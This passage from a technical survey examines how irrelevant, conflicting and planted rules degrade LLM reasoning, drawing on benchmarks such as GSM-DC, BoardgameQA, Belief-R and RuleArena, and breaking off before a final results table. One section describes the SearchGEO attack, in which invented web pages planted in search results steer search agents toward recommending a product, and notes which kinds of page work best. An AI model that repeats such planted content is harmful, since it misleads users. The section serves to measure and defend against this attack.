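RuleBench questions need only one rule, so they can't show how distractors affect a chain of reasoning. The best evidence on that comes from arithmetic. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a test in which a program can check every step of a solution. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced GSM-DC's forerunner, GSM-IC, which added a single irrelevant sentence to school maths problems.

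Each GSM-DC problem starts as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means the second quantity depends on the first. A program picks a path of a chosen length through the graph as the solution, then attaches distractor nodes off the path. The arrows run from the path to the distractors and never back, so the distractors can't affect the answer. Finally, the program turns each node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

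In a printed example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion markets. The question is how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The path is 3, 4, 16, but the printed answer is 1 because all the arithmetic is modulo 5, which keeps the numbers small. The two distractors are a stray fact about the Engineering Campus and a statement that the number of seafood markets is the sum of the three quantities on the path.

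These sentences work much like rules, though they aren't strictly rules, because each one gives a way to calculate a new quantity from known ones. Like the lounge rule, the seafood sentence applies but produces a result that is no use.

The checker gives three yes-or-no scores:

- **Path accuracy** requires that the solution uses every needed quantity and no others, even if the numbers are wrong.
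- **Step accuracy** requires that the calculations are right as well.
- **Answer accuracy** looks only at the final number.

A solution that passes on path and fails on steps therefore contains a miscalculation and nothing worse. GPT-4o-mini produced one when it followed the right path but worked out 3 − 4 as 0. (Modulo 5, it is 4.)

### How the errors grow

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both models are from early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

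Those numbers exaggerate the harm to answers. A model that works out the number of seafood markets and then correctly answers the question about meat markets fails on path and step accuracy, even though it made no mistake. Yang and colleagues report that answer accuracy stayed relatively high and attribute this to the models learning the answer format from the examples in the prompt. Correct but unnecessary steps would produce the same pattern, and so would lucky guesses, since there are only five possible answers.

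They also report that the error rate $E$ grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$, with an exponent that depends on the number of steps $s$:

$$E(m; s) \propto m^{\delta(s)}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, Yang and colleagues give $\delta \approx 0.11$ at two steps and $\delta \approx 0.49$ at five. The exponents are meant to show that distractors do more harm in longer problems, but the larger one is inconsistent with the scores. The step scores imply an error rate of 57% with one distractor and 81% with 15, which is a factor of 1.4 and an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would instead multiply the error rate by $15^{0.49} \approx 3.8$, taking it above 100%. The curves may well get steeper with depth, as Yang and colleagues say, but the exponents aren't a reliable measure of how much.

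### Wrong path or wrong sum?

The clearest breakdown of the errors comes from a small Llama model with one billion parameters, which Yang and colleagues trained on problems without distractors. It had a step accuracy of 82% on new problems of that kind with up to 15 steps. With distractors added, this fell to 36%, and the failures divide as follows:

| Outcome with distractors | Share of solutions |
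|---|---|
| Right path, right calculations | 35.9% |
| Right path, wrong calculation | 5.4% |
| Wrong path | 58.7% |

More than 90% of failures involve a wrong path. The true share of miscalculations is somewhat higher than the recorded share, because a solution with both kinds of error counts only as a wrong path.

Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors disrupt the arithmetic as well as the choice of path, because this model miscalculates more often on the right path than models trained with distractors do. But that compares differently trained models on the same problems, rather than the same model with and without distractors. This model's arithmetic may not have got worse, since about 13% of its right-path solutions contain a miscalculation and it failed 18% of problems without distractors.

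### What happens inside the model

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) looks for the parts of an inference step inside models. The study gave open models small problems with 8 to 18 facts and rules, and prompted them to write each step in a fixed format. The models were least certain when deciding which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. They wrote the rest of each step with high confidence. Even on these small problems, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

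To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. For the choice of rule, they moved the content of the needed rule to a different rule number, so that the model should pick, say, rule 7 instead of rule 4. They then ran the altered prompt but copied in the output of selected attention heads from the original run. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one.) If $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the original choice over the altered one, the effect of the copying is:

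$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the copied heads fully restore the original choice. Copying about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the preference for a fact or a rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head accounted for more than 30% of the effect on the choice of rule. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off about 3% of the heads, chosen from those involved in all three decisions, the models' step accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models often still wrote in the correct format but used the wrong rules. Switching off random heads did far less damage.

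The heads that match a rule's conditions against known facts sit in earlier layers than the heads that select the rule. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) also describes heads in Qwen3-8B that link newly derived facts to the rules they satisfy. If this layer order holds generally, the model has to reject a near miss like D2 at the matching stage, because the later heads would otherwise receive it as a rule that applies. This is a conjecture, since Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the number or kind of distractors.

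Binding also seems to happen in its own part of the model. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied models that had to evaluate formulas such as "not A or not B" without writing anything out. The middle layers looked up each variable's value in the stated facts. The analysis covers only problems that the model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version (38% of them for Llama-3.1-8B), so it doesn't show how binding fails.

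### Poor search, or a habit of using everything?

There are two common explanations for why models choose badly. One is that the model searches poorly. When several rules apply, it fails to identify which one leads to the answer, so it follows the wrong ones or stops without an answer. The other is that the model treats everything in its input as meant to be used, as is usually the case in a school exercise. In Ana's case, a model that searches poorly might follow the lounge rule and never reach G2. A model that tries to use everything might find G2 easily but then deduct a meal voucher from the fee.

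The explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is search, harm should increase with the number of rules that apply and the length of the chain, rules that don't connect to the facts should be mostly harmless, and many of the wrong answers should be "Unknown". If the problem is that models tend to use everything they are given, one unneeded sentence should be enough to cause an error on an easy problem, the distractor's content should appear in the answer, and a warning that some of the material is irrelevant should help.

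The older arithmetic results look like effects of the habit. In one GSM-IC problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age. There is almost nothing to search. Yet prompting methods that had all given the right answer (24) gave different answers from one another when a sentence was added about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports a similar problem that Llama-2-70B-chat got wrong because of one sentence about someone's books and got right once that sentence was removed. The recovery doesn't favour either explanation, because removing a distractor should help in both cases.

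Errors on chains of deductions look more like poor search. The unrelated rules in the test by Islam and colleagues did little harm, while the connected rules in *QMFOL* did a lot. Qwen3-32B's wrong answer to the hot-food problem, "Unknown", is also consistent with poor search. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which an early OpenAI model kept attempting wrong conclusions and took a long detour to a goal that followed directly from two of the premises.

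The kind of question may explain much of this contrast. A model can always add an extra number to a sum, but it has no obvious way to use an extra rule in a "true or false" answer. Ana's fee has to be calculated, so a model could get it wrong in either way.

GSM-DC could help decide between the explanations, because a habit of using everything in the problem should produce paths with extra quantities, while poor search should also produce paths with missing ones. But Yang and colleagues combine both kinds of error in a single path score. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), from which they took their sentence templates, suggests that some errors may start early, because on similar problems its method could predict a model's errors before the model began writing its solution.

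The family-relations questions in RuleBench don't fit either explanation well. Only one rule applies to each question, so there are no competing lines of reasoning to follow. In the error analysis, the models were told to choose a single rule, so they had no reason to use every rule, but they still often chose the wrong one. Those failures look more like the mistake with D2, where the model finds a rule of the right form and doesn't check its conditions closely enough.

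## What happens when a retrieved rule is false or contradicts another?

A model should ignore an irrelevant rule. When two rules conflict, it has to notice the conflict and then either decline to answer or decide which rule takes priority. Recent models can follow a stated priority between rules in fairly simple cases, but they have more trouble when priorities interact over several steps. If a false rule is retrieved without its correct counterpart, there is no conflict for the model to notice.

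### Ana's fee under different policies

Some habits that help against irrelevant rules, such as stopping at the first answer, can hide a conflict. Suppose the assistant's input contains G1, G2 and D4, with no note that the airline has withdrawn D4's 40-dollar charge. A model that derives two free bags from G1 and G2 and stops there gives the right fee, but only because it found that derivation first. If it had started with D4, it would have answered "40 dollars" just as confidently. To notice the conflict, it has to keep checking rules after it has an answer.

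It then needs a policy. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, distinguish three broad kinds: withhold all conclusions, rank the rules, or accept that there is a contradiction and continue reasoning around it. Suppose G2 comes from the airline's 2021 contract with its passengers and D4 from a web page published in 2024:

| Policy | Ana's fee | What the model needs to know |
|---|---|---|
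| Stop and report the conflict | No answer | That the rules clash |
| The newer rule wins | 40 dollars | When the airline published each rule |
| The more specific rule wins | Zero | Which rule covers the narrower group |
| The more authoritative rule wins | Zero | That the contract outranks the web page |
| Keep only undisputed conclusions | No answer, but Ana is still a priority member | Which conclusions the conflict affects |

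Choosing the most recent rule gives the wrong fee here because publication dates don't reflect the later withdrawal. Choosing by specificity and choosing by authority happen to give the same answer, but they wouldn't if D4 were in the contract and G2 on the web page. A working system's prompt therefore has to state which policy to follow.

None of these policies helps if the search returns D4 but misses G2, as the word-matching search for Ana's question did. The rules in the input then do not contradict each other, so a model could discover the error only from the withdrawal notice, another search, or what it already knows about the airline.

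### Four ways to change one problem

Bao and colleagues tested how models respond when someone alters a small set of rules. Their basic problem has one fact, that Anne is green or blue, and six rules:

1. Green people are cold.
2. Blue people are cold.
3. Cold people are rough.
4. Rough people are young.
5. Young people are cold.
6. Young people are nice.

The questions ask whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. All four answers are "True", since she is cold whichever colour she is and the rest follows. The test then changes the problem in four ways:

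- **Deleting a rule.** Without rule 5, nothing changes, because the model already knows that Anne is cold. Without rule 6, nothing shows that she is nice, so that answer becomes "False".
- **Adding a contradiction.** A new fact says that Anne is not cold or not nice, although the rules imply that she is both. The correct answer to every question is now "False".
- **Rewriting a rule.** An equivalent form, like those in RobustLR, leaves all the answers alone.
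- **Stacking rewrites.** Two to five rewrites together also leave the answers alone.

Three small models solved the unaltered problems perfectly, with these results on the altered ones:

| Change | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unneeded rule deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Needed rule deleted | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradictory fact added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
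| Two to five rewrites | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Bao and colleagues use the term "logic inertia" for this pattern, in which models keep making the deductions they have learned even when the premises no longer support them. They report that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, handled only 56% of 800 contradiction questions correctly, and Gemma-3-4B handled 44%.

### What the zeros and the 56% measure

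Much of the fall from 1.00 to 0.00 comes from the scoring, not from a failure to notice contradictions. The test labels every question "False", which Bao and colleagues acknowledge is a convention, and a model that hasn't learned it can't be expected to follow it. Applied to Ana's case, the convention would make "Ana checks two bags free", "Ana pays 40 dollars" and even "Ana is a priority member" false, although no rule contradicts her status. Islam and colleagues labelled their contradictions "Indeterminate", so the same response can be right on one test and wrong on the other.

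The small models are also scored on whole problems, so one answer that differs from the convention makes the problem wrong. A model that changed three of its four answers to "False" would still score zero. GPT-4o's 56% is the share of individual questions it got right. If it had an independent 56% chance of getting each of four questions right, it would get all four right only about 10% of the time ($0.56^4 \approx 0.10$). The two figures therefore can't show how much better GPT-4o is than the small models.

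The 56% figure also doesn't measure the share of contradictions that GPT-4o noticed. Bao and colleagues separately checked some of their labels with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. In that sample, 30 of the 42 contradiction questions had the answer "False" even before the special convention applied. If the 800 questions had a similar mix, a model that overlooked every contradiction would score about 71%.

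In this benchmark, "False" can mean that the statement is provably false, that nothing proves it, or that the premises conflict, and an airline's customer would want to know which applied. The same check in Lean confirmed 104 of the 105 "True" answers across all versions but only 30 of the 82 "False" ones, because it requires a proof that the statement is false.

Two other findings are more reliable. The small models mostly got the problem wrong when a needed rule was removed, and the correct answers there don't depend on how contradictions are handled. The error is like deleting G1 and still giving Ana her free bags. Bao and colleagues also read GPT-4o's written reasoning and found that, given "if A then B", "A" and "not B", the model often pointed out the inconsistency but still concluded B. The deduction is valid, but a user who saw only the final answer wouldn't learn about the conflict.

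The test also differs from the conflict between D4 and G2, which appears only after the model has applied both rules to Ana. Bao and colleagues' program adds a fact about Anne, although they describe the change as injecting a contradictory rule. The added fact is like a note saying that Ana doesn't get two free bags.

### Training a model to check first

To correct logic inertia, Bao and colleagues trained models to check the premises before deducing anything. The training has four stages.

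1. **Worked examples.** The model learns from 11,200 examples whose solutions all begin by verifying the facts.
2. **Preferences.** The model sees pairs of solutions to contradictory problems. One stops at the contradiction and the other carries on, and training makes the first more likely. (The method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.)
3. **Invariance.** The model learns to respond in the same way to equivalent wordings of a rule.
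4. **Rewards.** The model writes a solution, and a forward-chaining program works out the correct answer. The model earns +1 if its answer matches and −1 if it doesn't.

The third stage adds a penalty to the usual training loss. Let $x$ be the original problem, $\tilde{x}$ an equivalent rewrite, and $T$ the number of tokens in the model solution. The penalty is:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\text{KL}_t(x\,\|\,\tilde{x})+\text{KL}_t(\tilde{x}\,\|\,x)\right]$$

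$\text{KL}_t$ measures how much the model's predictions for token $t$ differ between the two wordings, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards writing the same solution for both wordings.

It also makes the model less sensitive to changes that matter. These are the scores at each stage:

| Model and stage | Unaltered | Needed rule deleted | Contradiction | Stacked rewrites |
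|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, stages 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, stage 3 added | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, all four stages | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-8B, stage 1 only | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B, stage 3 added | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, all four stages | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After the third stage, the smaller model handled rewrites almost perfectly but missed most contradictions. The rewards restored its sensitivity because the forward-chaining program gives the same answer for equivalent wordings and a different one when a needed rule is missing. The smaller model's final score on stacked rewrites was 0.773, while the larger model finished with perfect scores throughout. The smaller model already had perfect scores in the other three columns after two stages, so the last two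 stages together improved only its score on rewrites.

The perfect scores may be largely due to the template. All the problems come from one pattern, in 80 groups for training and 20 for testing, with different names and some variation in the rules. In the printed example, "not cold or not nice" conflicts with the other facts and rules only after a model has worked out that Anne is cold, then rough, then young, then nice. Yet the preferred solutions in the second stage detect the contradiction in step 1 and stop in step 2, with no deduction in between. A model could learn to do this by answering "False" whenever it sees a fact of the form "not this or not that". Adding a harmless fact of the same form, such as "Anne is not cold or not tall", would test for this shortcut.

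Bao and colleagues offer some evidence from outside the template. After the full training, a model with half a billion parameters correctly labelled 89% of contradictory sentence pairs from MNLI, a general language test, compared with 34% after ordinary training. But that score covers only contradictory pairs, so a model that labelled every pair contradictory would score 100%. The results for the comparison methods also need checking, because the paper gives one model, trained on varied data without the checking step, two scores on the contradiction test, 0.972 in one table and 0.000 in another.

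### When the prompt says which rule wins

If an airline knows that its contract takes precedence over its web pages, it can tell the model so. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of whether models can reason with this kind of information. Each problem gives the state of an invented board game, some rules that may conflict, and the order of precedence among them. The model has to judge whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown, and each answer is correct for a third of the problems.

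Their opening example uses travel rules. A notice from 20 April requires all travellers from country X to country Y to show a negative Covid test. A notice from 27 April exempts anyone staying less than a month. Fiona is going for five days, so both notices apply, and the later one wins. (The later notice is also more specific, so the example doesn't show which of the two principles a model is following.)

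The work needed to resolve a conflict depends on which rule has priority. If the airline ranks G2 above D4, a model can stop once it has shown that G2 applies to Ana. If D4 ranks higher, the model must also check that D4 doesn't apply before it can use G2. On average, in half of the conflicts in the standard version of BoardgameQA, the higher-ranking rule contradicts the conclusion but one of its conditions fails. A model that considers only the ranking will wrongly follow that rule.

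The models available in 2023 handled conflicting rules badly. Each time Kazemi and colleagues raised the proportion of conflicts, accuracy fell for all four models in the conflict experiment. BERT, which they had trained on the task, did little better than chance once conflicts arose at half the steps. PaLM 540B, a large Google model given a few examples, usually selected the right rules but often resolved the conflicts wrongly. In a manual check of 50 answers per model, correct labels often came with incorrect proofs. Adding many distracting facts and rules lowered accuracy further, sharply for the trained models and slightly for PaLM 540B.

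Newer models do much better. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) used problems of the same kind with longer chains of reasoning. GPT-4o scored 41%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 53% and 75.5%. (With 200 questions, the margin of error is 6 or 7 points.) By September 2026, Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model with only four billion parameters, had scored 92.8% on the original BoardgameQA (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026, *ArgGYM*). So the original test is now fairly easy, at least for models that reason before they answer.

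### When priorities apply to whole arguments

Saying which rule outranks which doesn't always settle a conflict between chains of rules. The case for Ana's free bags uses G1 and then G2, while the case for the charge uses only D4. Suppose the airline ranks G2 above D4 and D4 above G1, because G1 comes from an old leaflet. There are two common ways to compare the arguments:

- **Last link.** Only the last rule in each argument counts. G2 outranks D4, so the bags are free.
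- **Weakest link.** All the rules in each argument count. In the strict version, an argument is only as good as its worst rule. D4 outranks G1, so Ana pays 40 dollars.

Both methods are reasonable, but they give different fees from the same ranking. The first is based on which rule applies most directly to the question, and the second on how far one can trust the whole argument.

ArgGYM tests such cases with 1,440 problems in symbolic notation and uses a program to check the answers. Its twelve tasks include working out which claims survive a conflict and changing a set of rules so that a given claim wins. The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems. Qwen3.5-4B, which did very well on BoardgameQA, solved 22.4%. A solution counts only if every part is right, so these scores are lower than the share of correct individual judgements, but the gap between the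 two benchmarks is still large.

Accuracy depended heavily on the method of comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of last-link problems overall and 71.8% of weakest-link ones. On the task of deciding which claims survive, its accuracy was 96.7% with last-link and 26.7% with weakest-link. Deveci and colleagues generated the two sets separately, so the weakest-link problems may have been harder in other ways. To check this, they gave Qwen3.5-4B the same sets of rules under both methods. Its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 26.7% when they changed weakest-link problems to last-link. When they changed last-link problems to weakest-link, it fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance. The method therefore seems to matter in itself, though this check covers one small model and one task.

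Deveci and colleagues tested neither Claude nor OpenAI's proprietary models, so these figures leave out some of the strongest models. For a working rulebook, it is safer to write an exception into the rule itself where possible. "This charge does not apply to priority members" is easier to follow than a general principle for comparing arguments.

### When a new rule only hints at an exception

Many rules neither contradict each other nor state a priority, yet a reader may still understand one as limiting another. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested this with Belief-R, a set of questions modelled on an experiment in psychology. The model first reads two premises:

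- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

The model should conclude that she will study late. It then gets a third premise. If the premise is "If she has textbooks to read, she will study late", the conclusion should stay, because textbooks are another reason to study. If the premise is "If the library stays open, she will study late", most people infer that the library must be open for her to study late, so the correct answer becomes that she may or may not study late.

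Belief-R has 1,074 questions where the conclusion should change and 670 where it should stay. Its main score averages a model's accuracy on the two groups, so a model that never changes its conclusion gets 50%. In 2024, Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, and none scored much above 50%. Many smaller models almost never withdrew a conclusion. The larger models did so more often, but those that were good at updating tended to withdraw conclusions that should have stayed. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much.

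Unlike BoardgameQA, Belief-R has not become easy for small reasoning models. Deveci and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.9% on it and almost never revised a conclusion. Training the model on ArgGYM problems raised its score on new problems of that kind from 20% to 53%, but its Belief-R score barely changed, at 49.6%.

It isn't clear that the model is wrong, though. The question asks what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true. Taken literally, the premise about the library only adds a second sufficient reason for studying late, so by monotonicity the original conclusion still follows. The expected answer is based on what people usually mean by such statements, and Wilie and colleagues kept only questions where at least four of five annotators agreed, about 65% of the original set. So a model that scores 50% may be unable to revise its conclusions, or it may be treating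 "if" as in formal logic.

Ana's airline could cause the same confusion by adding a rule that a priority member checks two bags free if the aircraft has room in the hold. A strict reasoner would read this as another way to get free bags, while most passengers would read it as a new condition on the old rule. If the airline means the second, it should write "only if", because neither a better retriever nor a more logical model will supply the missing "only".

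### When someone plants the false content

Some people write web pages in the hope that AI systems will retrieve and repeat them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this works. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The model can search the web, but for each question the test replaces one or three of the top ten results with invented pages that promote a particular product or service. The attack succeeds if the model recommends that product or service.

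Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of planted content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product in 264 attempts, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of its attempts. The rate was 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance.

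Text hidden from human readers rarely worked. Pages that looked authoritative or seemed to confirm one another worked much more often, and a combination of the two succeeded 37% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages appeared to come from different sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing the position of the planted pages in the results made little difference. The number of agreeing sources seems to have influenced the model's answers without any check on whether those sources were independent.

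A warning in the prompt to examine sources and cross-check claims helped only partly, lowering the attack success rate from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax-M2.7. Suspicion can also lead models to reject accurate information. In a smaller test, models had to recommend add-ons for an AI agent program called OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten fake add-ons, but with clean search results it also wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its real add-ons in eight cases out of ten. GPT-5.4-mini gave good answers in all ten cases with clean results but recommended all ten fake add-ons.

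Two other studies suggest that the problem goes beyond product recommendations. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) placed a single plausible but false article among the search results in a simulated web. The accuracy of six leading models collapsed, even though truthful articles were available. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) uses 247 cases to test defences against misinformation in ordinary-looking web pages. Existing safeguards mostly failed, while a simple new defence prevented many of the errors and reduced usefulness only slightly.

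### From planted claims to planted rules

The rates in SearchGEO can't be applied directly to rulebooks. Chen and colleagues assume that the planted pages reach the top of the search results, which is much harder to arrange in an airline's own rule collection than on the open web. An airline can also keep an official copy of each rule, with its date and status, and check retrieved rules against it, whereas there is no official list of true product recommendations.

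In other ways, a false rule could be more dangerous than a false recommendation. A model can discount an unfamiliar brand because its training covered the established ones, but it usually has no other source for an airline's fees. It may also have instructions to apply the rules it receives, and GPT-3.5-turbo almost always applied RuleBench's invented family rules when no other rules were present. A false rule early in a chain can also make every later step wrong. If someone planted a rule that gold cards no longer give priority status, Ana would lose her lounge access as well as her free bags, even though G2 and D3 were both correct.

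The finding about agreeing sources is the most likely to carry over to rules, and the problem could arise without an attacker. An airline that withdraws a charge may leave it in an old leaflet, an FAQ page and a partner's website. A search could return all three alongside a single copy of the current rule. If the model counts sources, it will apply the withdrawn charge. This is a prediction from tests with product pages, since SearchGEO contains no chains of rules and RuleWorld contains no conflicting rules.

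## Does the effect appear with real tax, travel and legal rules?

The effect does appear with real rules, at least in models from 2024. In an experiment with US tax forms, irrelevant rules clearly lowered the accuracy of every model tested, while meaningless text of the same length made little difference. But the extra forms may also have given the models more to calculate, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Most other tests with real rules never vary the number of irrelevant ones, so their low scores could come from distraction or from the difficulty of the rules themselves.

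### What real rulebooks add

Real rules contain exceptions and thresholds that can turn a needed rule into a distractor. American Airlines charges extra for heavy bags and for large bags, but it charges only the higher fee for a bag that is both. US taxpayers must use a table to find their tax if their taxable income is below $100,000 and a worksheet otherwise, so a one-dollar difference in income can change which of the two is irrelevant.

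Bankruptcy law adds cross-references and differences between states. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from US exemption laws, which let debtors protect some property from their creditors. States set different limits, and where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing determines which state's law applies. If Wisconsin's law applies, Oregon's rule on cars is a near miss, because it covers the same kind of property but is from the wrong state. Some of these laws let debtors add the unused part of one exemption to another, while under others, claiming one exemption rules out a second.

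Exceptions seem to be especially hard. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models on scenarios governed by 200 complex rules, with reasoning modes switched off where possible. It reports consistently low scores where an exception determines whether a rule applies. In real cases, the facts are also scattered across many documents, while benchmarks typically use simplified scenarios, as *RuleTrek* (2026) points out.

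### RuleArena

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains 95 real rules and 816 problems in three areas. In the airline problems, which are much like Ana's case, a model must work out what passengers have to pay for their tickets and bags. In the NBA problems, it must decide whether teams' signings and trades comply with the league's salary rules. In the tax problems, it must calculate how much income tax a person or family owes.

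The model receives the rules without having to search for them, in inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, and has to work out which ones apply. Each area has three levels of difficulty, with more bags, more teams and players, or more tax forms. These are two of the models' scores without a worked example in the prompt:

| Area | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 0% |
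| Airline | o1-preview | 54% | 37% | 21% |
| NBA | GPT-4o | 40% | 26% | 24% |
| NBA | o1-preview | 44% | 47% | 24% |
| Tax | GPT-4o | 42% | 7% | 0% |
| Tax | o1-preview | 72% | 28% | 19% |

Models can get most steps right and still score low. On Level 2 tax problems, GPT-4o used 96% of the needed rules and correctly applied 95% of the rules it used. But small error rates add up over a long tax return. A model with 95% accuracy per line would get all of 50 lines right only about 8% of the time.

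### Which rules did the models use?

Zhou and colleagues measured rule use in three ways. Recall is the share of needed rules that the model used, precision is the share of used rules that were needed, and application correctness is the share of used rules that it applied correctly. GPT-4o extracted this information from each written solution.

Precision should fall when a model applies an irrelevant rule, but on airline and tax problems it was 100% for every model at every level. This is weak evidence that the models weren't distracted, because GPT-4o filled in a template based on the correct calculation for those two areas, which left little room to record an extra rule. In one error shown in the paper, a model charged $200 for an overweight bag and added $30 because it was also too large. The $30 charge should not have counted, but Zhou and colleagues treat the mistake as a failure to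 recall the rule that only the higher charge applies.

For the NBA problems, GPT-4o marked which of the 54 rules each solution used. Average precision was only 47% to 75%, depending on the model, the level and the prompt. Four of the five rules with the lowest precision resembled another rule that applies in different circumstances. In one case, a team was $588,000 below the league's salary cap, and a model let it use an allowance meant for teams above the cap. This is the same kind of mistake as applying D2 to Ana's international flight.

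NBA recall is less reliable because the list used to check NBA solutions omits some needed rules, and the scoring counts those rules as missed whatever the model does. Xiao and Cai (2026) found these omissions in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks.

A worked example can also make a model use rules where they don't belong. One example in the NBA prompt involved a rule on how much of a team's salary space a free agent takes up. The models never used this rule without the example. With it, they used the rule in 23% of the cases that needed it, but about four in five of their uses were wrong. On the hardest NBA problems, the six models' average accuracy fell from 26% to 20% when the prompt included the example.

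### Tax forms full of zeros

To measure distraction directly, Zhou and colleagues gave models the Level 1 tax problems in three versions:

- **Standard.** The model receives the usual forms.
- **Distractor.** Extra tax forms follow the usual ones, and all their amounts are zero. A self-employment form, for instance, shouldn't change the tax of someone with no such income.
- **Placeholder.** An equal amount of meaningless text takes the place of the extra rules.

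The placeholder version controls for length, which most tests of real rules don't do. The extra forms significantly lowered accuracy for all the models tested, while the meaningless text lowered it only slightly. *QMFOL* found the same pattern with synthetic rules.

But a form full of zeros differs somewhat from the meal-voucher rule. The tax prompt requires the model to calculate every blank field, so the extra forms may have added lines to work out, while the filler added none. Mistakes on those lines can also affect the answer, because a tax return combines amounts from several forms. If a model wrongly calculates a $500 credit on a form that should come to zero, the final tax will be $500 too low. In GSM-DC, the arithmetic test with distractor nodes, no distractor feeds into the answer.

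Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from extra arithmetic rather than from failing to recognise irrelevant rules. Filling in every line of the extra forms in advance would keep the irrelevant rules but remove most of the added work.

### Newer scores and a faulty answer key

Models have become much better at the tax problems. Across all three levels, GPT-4o solved 16% and o1-preview solved 40%. Xiao and Cai's November 2026 audit reports 65% for Gemma 4 31B, 70% for Haiku 5.5 and 80% for GPT6 Luna.

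Some of the remaining errors were in the answer key. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer subtracts one amount from another and enters zero if the result is zero or less. The program that produced the official answers did the subtraction but didn't replace negative results with zero. For one taxpayer it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero, so the official answer was a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 official answers and raised the three scores to 73%, 75% and 87%.

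This mistake lowers scores in general, but it probably doesn't explain the distractor result, because the correct tax is the same in all three versions of a problem. Xiao and Cai ran only the ordinary problems, so they didn't test whether forms full of zeros would still mislead newer models.

### DeonticBench

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, assembled 6,232 tasks from five sets, including RuleArena's airline problems and housing questions from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. The model always receives the law it is supposed to need:

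| Area | Tasks | Average length of the law | Same text for every task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amounts | 100 | 6,118 tokens | Yes |
| Federal tax, true or false claims | 276 | 6,118 tokens | Yes |
| Airline baggage | 300 | 3,626 tokens | Yes |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 2,219 tokens | No |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 436 tokens | No |

A claim about a single tax exemption comes with the whole tax text, most of which is likely to be irrelevant. The housing and immigration tasks come only with provisions selected for the case. Dou and colleagues never add or remove irrelevant provisions while keeping the rest of a task the same, so the benchmark can't show how much harm those provisions do.

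The published scores cover only hard subsets of 28 to 80 tasks. The model either answers directly or translates the law and the facts into a Prolog program, which then computes the answer. These are the results for four models from 2025:

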